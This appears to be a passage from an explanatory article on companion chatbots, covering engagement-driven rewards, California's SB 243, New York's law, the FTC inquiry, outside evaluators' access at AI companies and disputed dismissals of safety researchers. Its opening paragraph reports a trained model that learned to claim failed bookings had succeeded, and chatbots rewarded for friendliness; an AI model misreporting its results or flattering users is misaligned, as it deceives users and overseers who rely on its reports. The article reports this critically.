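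Asking users to judge a chatbot later only partly solves the problem. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the friendly chatbot's extra appeal shrank over the month but did not disappear, so a delayed rating would have reduced the reward for friendliness without removing it. Someone whose quarrel has hardened may also still believe that the chatbot was right. Counting completed tasks avoids this problem for bookings, but a conversation about grief leaves no equivalent record of success. Even for bookings, the count has to come from the booking system, because the model that Williams and colleagues trained learned to claim that failed bookings had worked.

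### Laws and the federal inquiry

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates *companion chatbots*, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, however companies market them. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. They must also maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

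The reminder will rarely appear, judging by OpenAI's trial with MIT, in which the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day. The trial did not include teenagers, however. An earlier draft of the bill would have required operators to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, which encourage more use. Legislators removed that requirement, so the law deals more with crises and disclosure than with engagement. The right to sue may prove more important, since it lets families bring a claim without relying on old rules about defective products.

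New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human. These requirements cover users of all ages, and only the attorney general can enforce them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said it might lead to a total ban on minors using them. In the US Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, it would make companies verify users' ages and bar minors from AI companions.

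The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry could reveal more than any of these laws. Its September 2025 orders, which also went to Alphabet, Instagram, Snap and xAI, cover how the companies test for harm before and after launch and how they make money from engagement. The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies are slow, and a chatbot company would replace its models many times before a report came out. The commission sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

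### Access to internal findings

A company can protect users reasonably well or badly whether or not it publishes its research, but disclosure lets outsiders find out which. SB 243 requires a little disclosure, in that operators must report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because of more distress, better detection or more users.

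Some former OpenAI staff say the company's priorities have narrowed its research. According to Briefly's copy of a Financial Times report, the economist Tom Cunningham suggested on leaving that OpenAI was straying from impartial research towards work that promoted the company. Two people familiar with the researcher Andrea Vallone's departure said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. These accounts come from former staff or unnamed sources, and neither includes an example of a finding that OpenAI suppressed.

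In autumn 2026, two AI companies gave outside assessors internal access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

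These arrangements are more open than Meta's settlement with the states, which keeps the auditor's full reports confidential, but they are weaker because the companies agreed to them voluntarily and no court enforces them. The four organisations are also known mainly for studying what models can do, whether they deceive and how they work internally. To learn whether growth harms users, an assessor would need the A/B tests that compare retention with signs of distress. A company could plausibly call those results confidential, and even a narrow redaction of the retention figures would prevent readers from learning whether growth harms users.

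Staff need to know what they may tell an assessor. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

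Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule on confidential information while doing the work the company hired them for. Outsiders would need to see the policy and the messages to judge. An earlier dismissal is just as hard to assess. In February, KFGO summarised a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who opposed its plans for erotica in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

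Whatever the reasons for the October dismissals, other employees may now hesitate to share unwelcome results with an assessor. If they say nothing, there will be no record of the conversation to recover, whereas a court could order Meta to produce the versions that existed before its lawyers' edits. Written rules on what staff may share, and protection for those who follow them, would reduce that risk without giving employees an unlimited right to disclose information.
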